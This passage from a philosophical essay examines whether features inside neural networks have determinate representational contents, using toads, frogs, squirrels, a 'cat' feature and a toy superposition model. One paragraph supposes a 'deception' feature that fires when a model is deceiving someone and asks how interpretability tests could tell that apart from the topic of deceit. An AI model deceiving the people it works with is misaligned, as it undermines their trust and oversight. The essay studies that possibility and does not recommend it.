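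Machine learning gives this view some support. Yetman cites William Ramsey's complaint that researchers apply the word "representation" to almost anything that plays a causal role between a network's input and its output, so the word adds nothing. Imagine a component that adds up all the activations in a layer and scales them down whenever the total is above 100. If the total is 200, it halves every activation. We could say it represents how busy the input image is, but the arithmetic already explains everything the component does.

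The main worry is that explanations by mechanism alone leave out what different cases have in common. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. An account of its nerves and muscles will differ for every route, but a single explanation covers them all if we say that the squirrel represents the feeder's location and its own. Similarly, tracing the calculation from pixels to the answer "cat" gives a different explanation for every photograph.

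Someone who prefers mechanism can concede this for the cat feature and still deny content to the scaling component. More boldly, they can reply that even the cat feature can be explained without content, because "This feature usually fires when there is a cat" also covers all the photographs and mentions only a correlation. Egan has made a similar objection to Shea's own theory, which Shea reports as the complaint that the theory leaves contents with no explanatory role. If the correlation and the mechanism together explain the network's successes, content mainly adds a standard by which some firings are wrong.

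### A precise content without a word for it

Sometimes a content looks indeterminate or disjunctive only because we lack a word for it. Before anyone studied toads closely, the natural label for the cells' activity would have been "worm, cricket, millipede or small mouse". That label is wrong because it includes worms moving sideways and excludes strips of cardboard. The disjunction disappears once researchers describe the shape and its motion exactly and call the combination "worm-like".

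For some features, the right description may be harder to find. In machine learning, the "Clever Hans problem" is a network's reliance on shortcuts that fail on new cases, such as using snow to identify wolves. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite situation, where a network does well on new cases because it tracks something real for which no human has a concept. One of Boge's examples of a successful network is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as experiments in about two thirds of the test cases, but it is hard to work out which concepts, if any, lie behind this success.

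We can sometimes tell this situation apart from indeterminacy by inventing a word and testing it. Suppose the cat feature fires on most cats, some foxes and a few small dogs, and researchers notice that all these animals have ears longer than their muzzles. They call such animals "earish" and test the labels "cat or fox" and "earish" on 200 new pictures, because anyone can invent a word that fits the old ones. If "cat or fox" correctly predicts the feature's response to 150 of the pictures and "earish" to 190, the boundary looked untidy because we lacked a word for it.

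A new word doesn't rule out every rival content, though. The feature might represent earish animals, or just an earish outline in the picture. If these two contents predict different firings or different effects on later layers, we need more tests. If their predictions are the same and the feature meets a theory's conditions for representing both, its content is indeterminate according to that theory. People with different theories will therefore disagree about which cases are indeterminate. Failing to find a word for a feature's content is only weak evidence that the content is indeterminate, since the right description may be one that nobody has thought of.

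### A fox and a false car

We can compare the positions on two cases. In the first, the cat feature fires on a fox. In the second, the toy model with five properties in two dimensions outputs a car when only a cat and a tree are present.

| Position | Cat feature, fox | Car direction, cat with tree |
|---|---|---|
| One content, as Neander would choose it | accurate: the fox is cat-shaped | error |
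| One content, as Shea would choose it | error, if the task is naming animals | error |
| Several contents | error as "cat", accurate as "cat-shaped thing" | error on every remaining candidate |
| Content as a gloss | depends on what we want to explain | error if we want to explain how well the network restores its inputs |
| Mechanism alone | neither accurate nor an error | neither accurate nor an error |

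Surprisingly, the positions that assign contents agree more about the superposed direction than about the cat feature, because the toy model's training penalised the false car. Training in a real network may not do this, so a superposed direction there could be as hard to interpret as the cat feature. If it blends fur and pointed ears, it might also have a precise content that we have no word for.

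The size of the bias and the overlaps between the directions fully explain, in mechanical terms, why the network outputs the false car. To call that output *wrong*, we also have to say what the network was supposed to do.

### Does choosing a content change any prediction?

Experiments can distinguish between some candidate contents, as the patching example with "cat" and "cat or fox" showed. But interpreting a feature as "cat" and interpreting it as "cat-shaped thing" may predict the same results for every experiment on a network whose parameters stay fixed.

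If the network continues to learn, that might still give us a reason to prefer one content over another. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks when it has just heard the pop of a BB gun. If its state represented specks, the frog would now be missing some of them, so learning would have made it worse at representing. It seems better to say that the state represented flies all along. Similarly, suppose developers train a network to label statues of cats "not a cat", and the cat feature stops firing on statues. This is an improvement if the feature represents cats.

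This argument isn't decisive. The state's content might change during learning, a suggestion Bergman credits to Peter Schulte, in which case learning is weak evidence of what the content was beforehand. We could also have predicted the change in the cat feature from the labels and the training method, without deciding what the feature represented. Someone who believes in a single content can answer that we want to know which firings are faults, as well as make predictions. That answer works only if we need a single content to identify faults.

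### Does error need a determinate content?

There isn't always a fact about which content is right. Suppose the cat feature fires 100 times, on 90 cats, 8 stuffed cats and 2 cars. If it represents cats, 10 of those firings are mistakes. If it represents cat-shaped things, only the 2 car firings are. A developer who can tolerate an error rate of 10% doesn't have to choose between the two contents.

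The range of error rates can be much wider. A "deception" feature might fire 100 times, on 5 cases where the model is deceiving someone, 90 passages about deceit and 5 unrelated texts. Its error rate is 95% if it represents the model's own deception and 5% if it represents the topic of deceit, assuming that the 5 deceptive cases also concern deceit. The developer badly needs to know which of these the feature represents. Tests could probably tell the two apart, so it would be a mistake to call the feature's content indeterminate before trying them.

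### Should we treat simple and complex systems alike?

Bergman doesn't extend indeterminacy to ordinary human beliefs. The frog's state connects one kind of stimulus with one kind of behaviour, whereas a belief can arise in many ways and guide many different actions, so its content can't be a single trigger or the conditions in which one particular action succeeds. That leaves the condition that helps all the belief's uses succeed. For the belief that it is raining, this condition is that it is raining. Bergman admits that this argument is somewhat impressionistic.

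If this contrast is right, a feature in a small image classifier may be like the frog's state, while a feature that a large model activates by many routes and uses in many ways is more like a belief. Neander and Egan both reject the contrast. Neander thinks even the toad's state has a determinate content, and Egan thinks content is a gloss on people's states as much as on frogs'.

The comparison with beliefs also holds only if a feature's many uses all succeed under the same condition. But one later component might work properly only when there is a cat, and another whenever there is something cat-shaped. Adding more uses could then make the feature's content less determinate.
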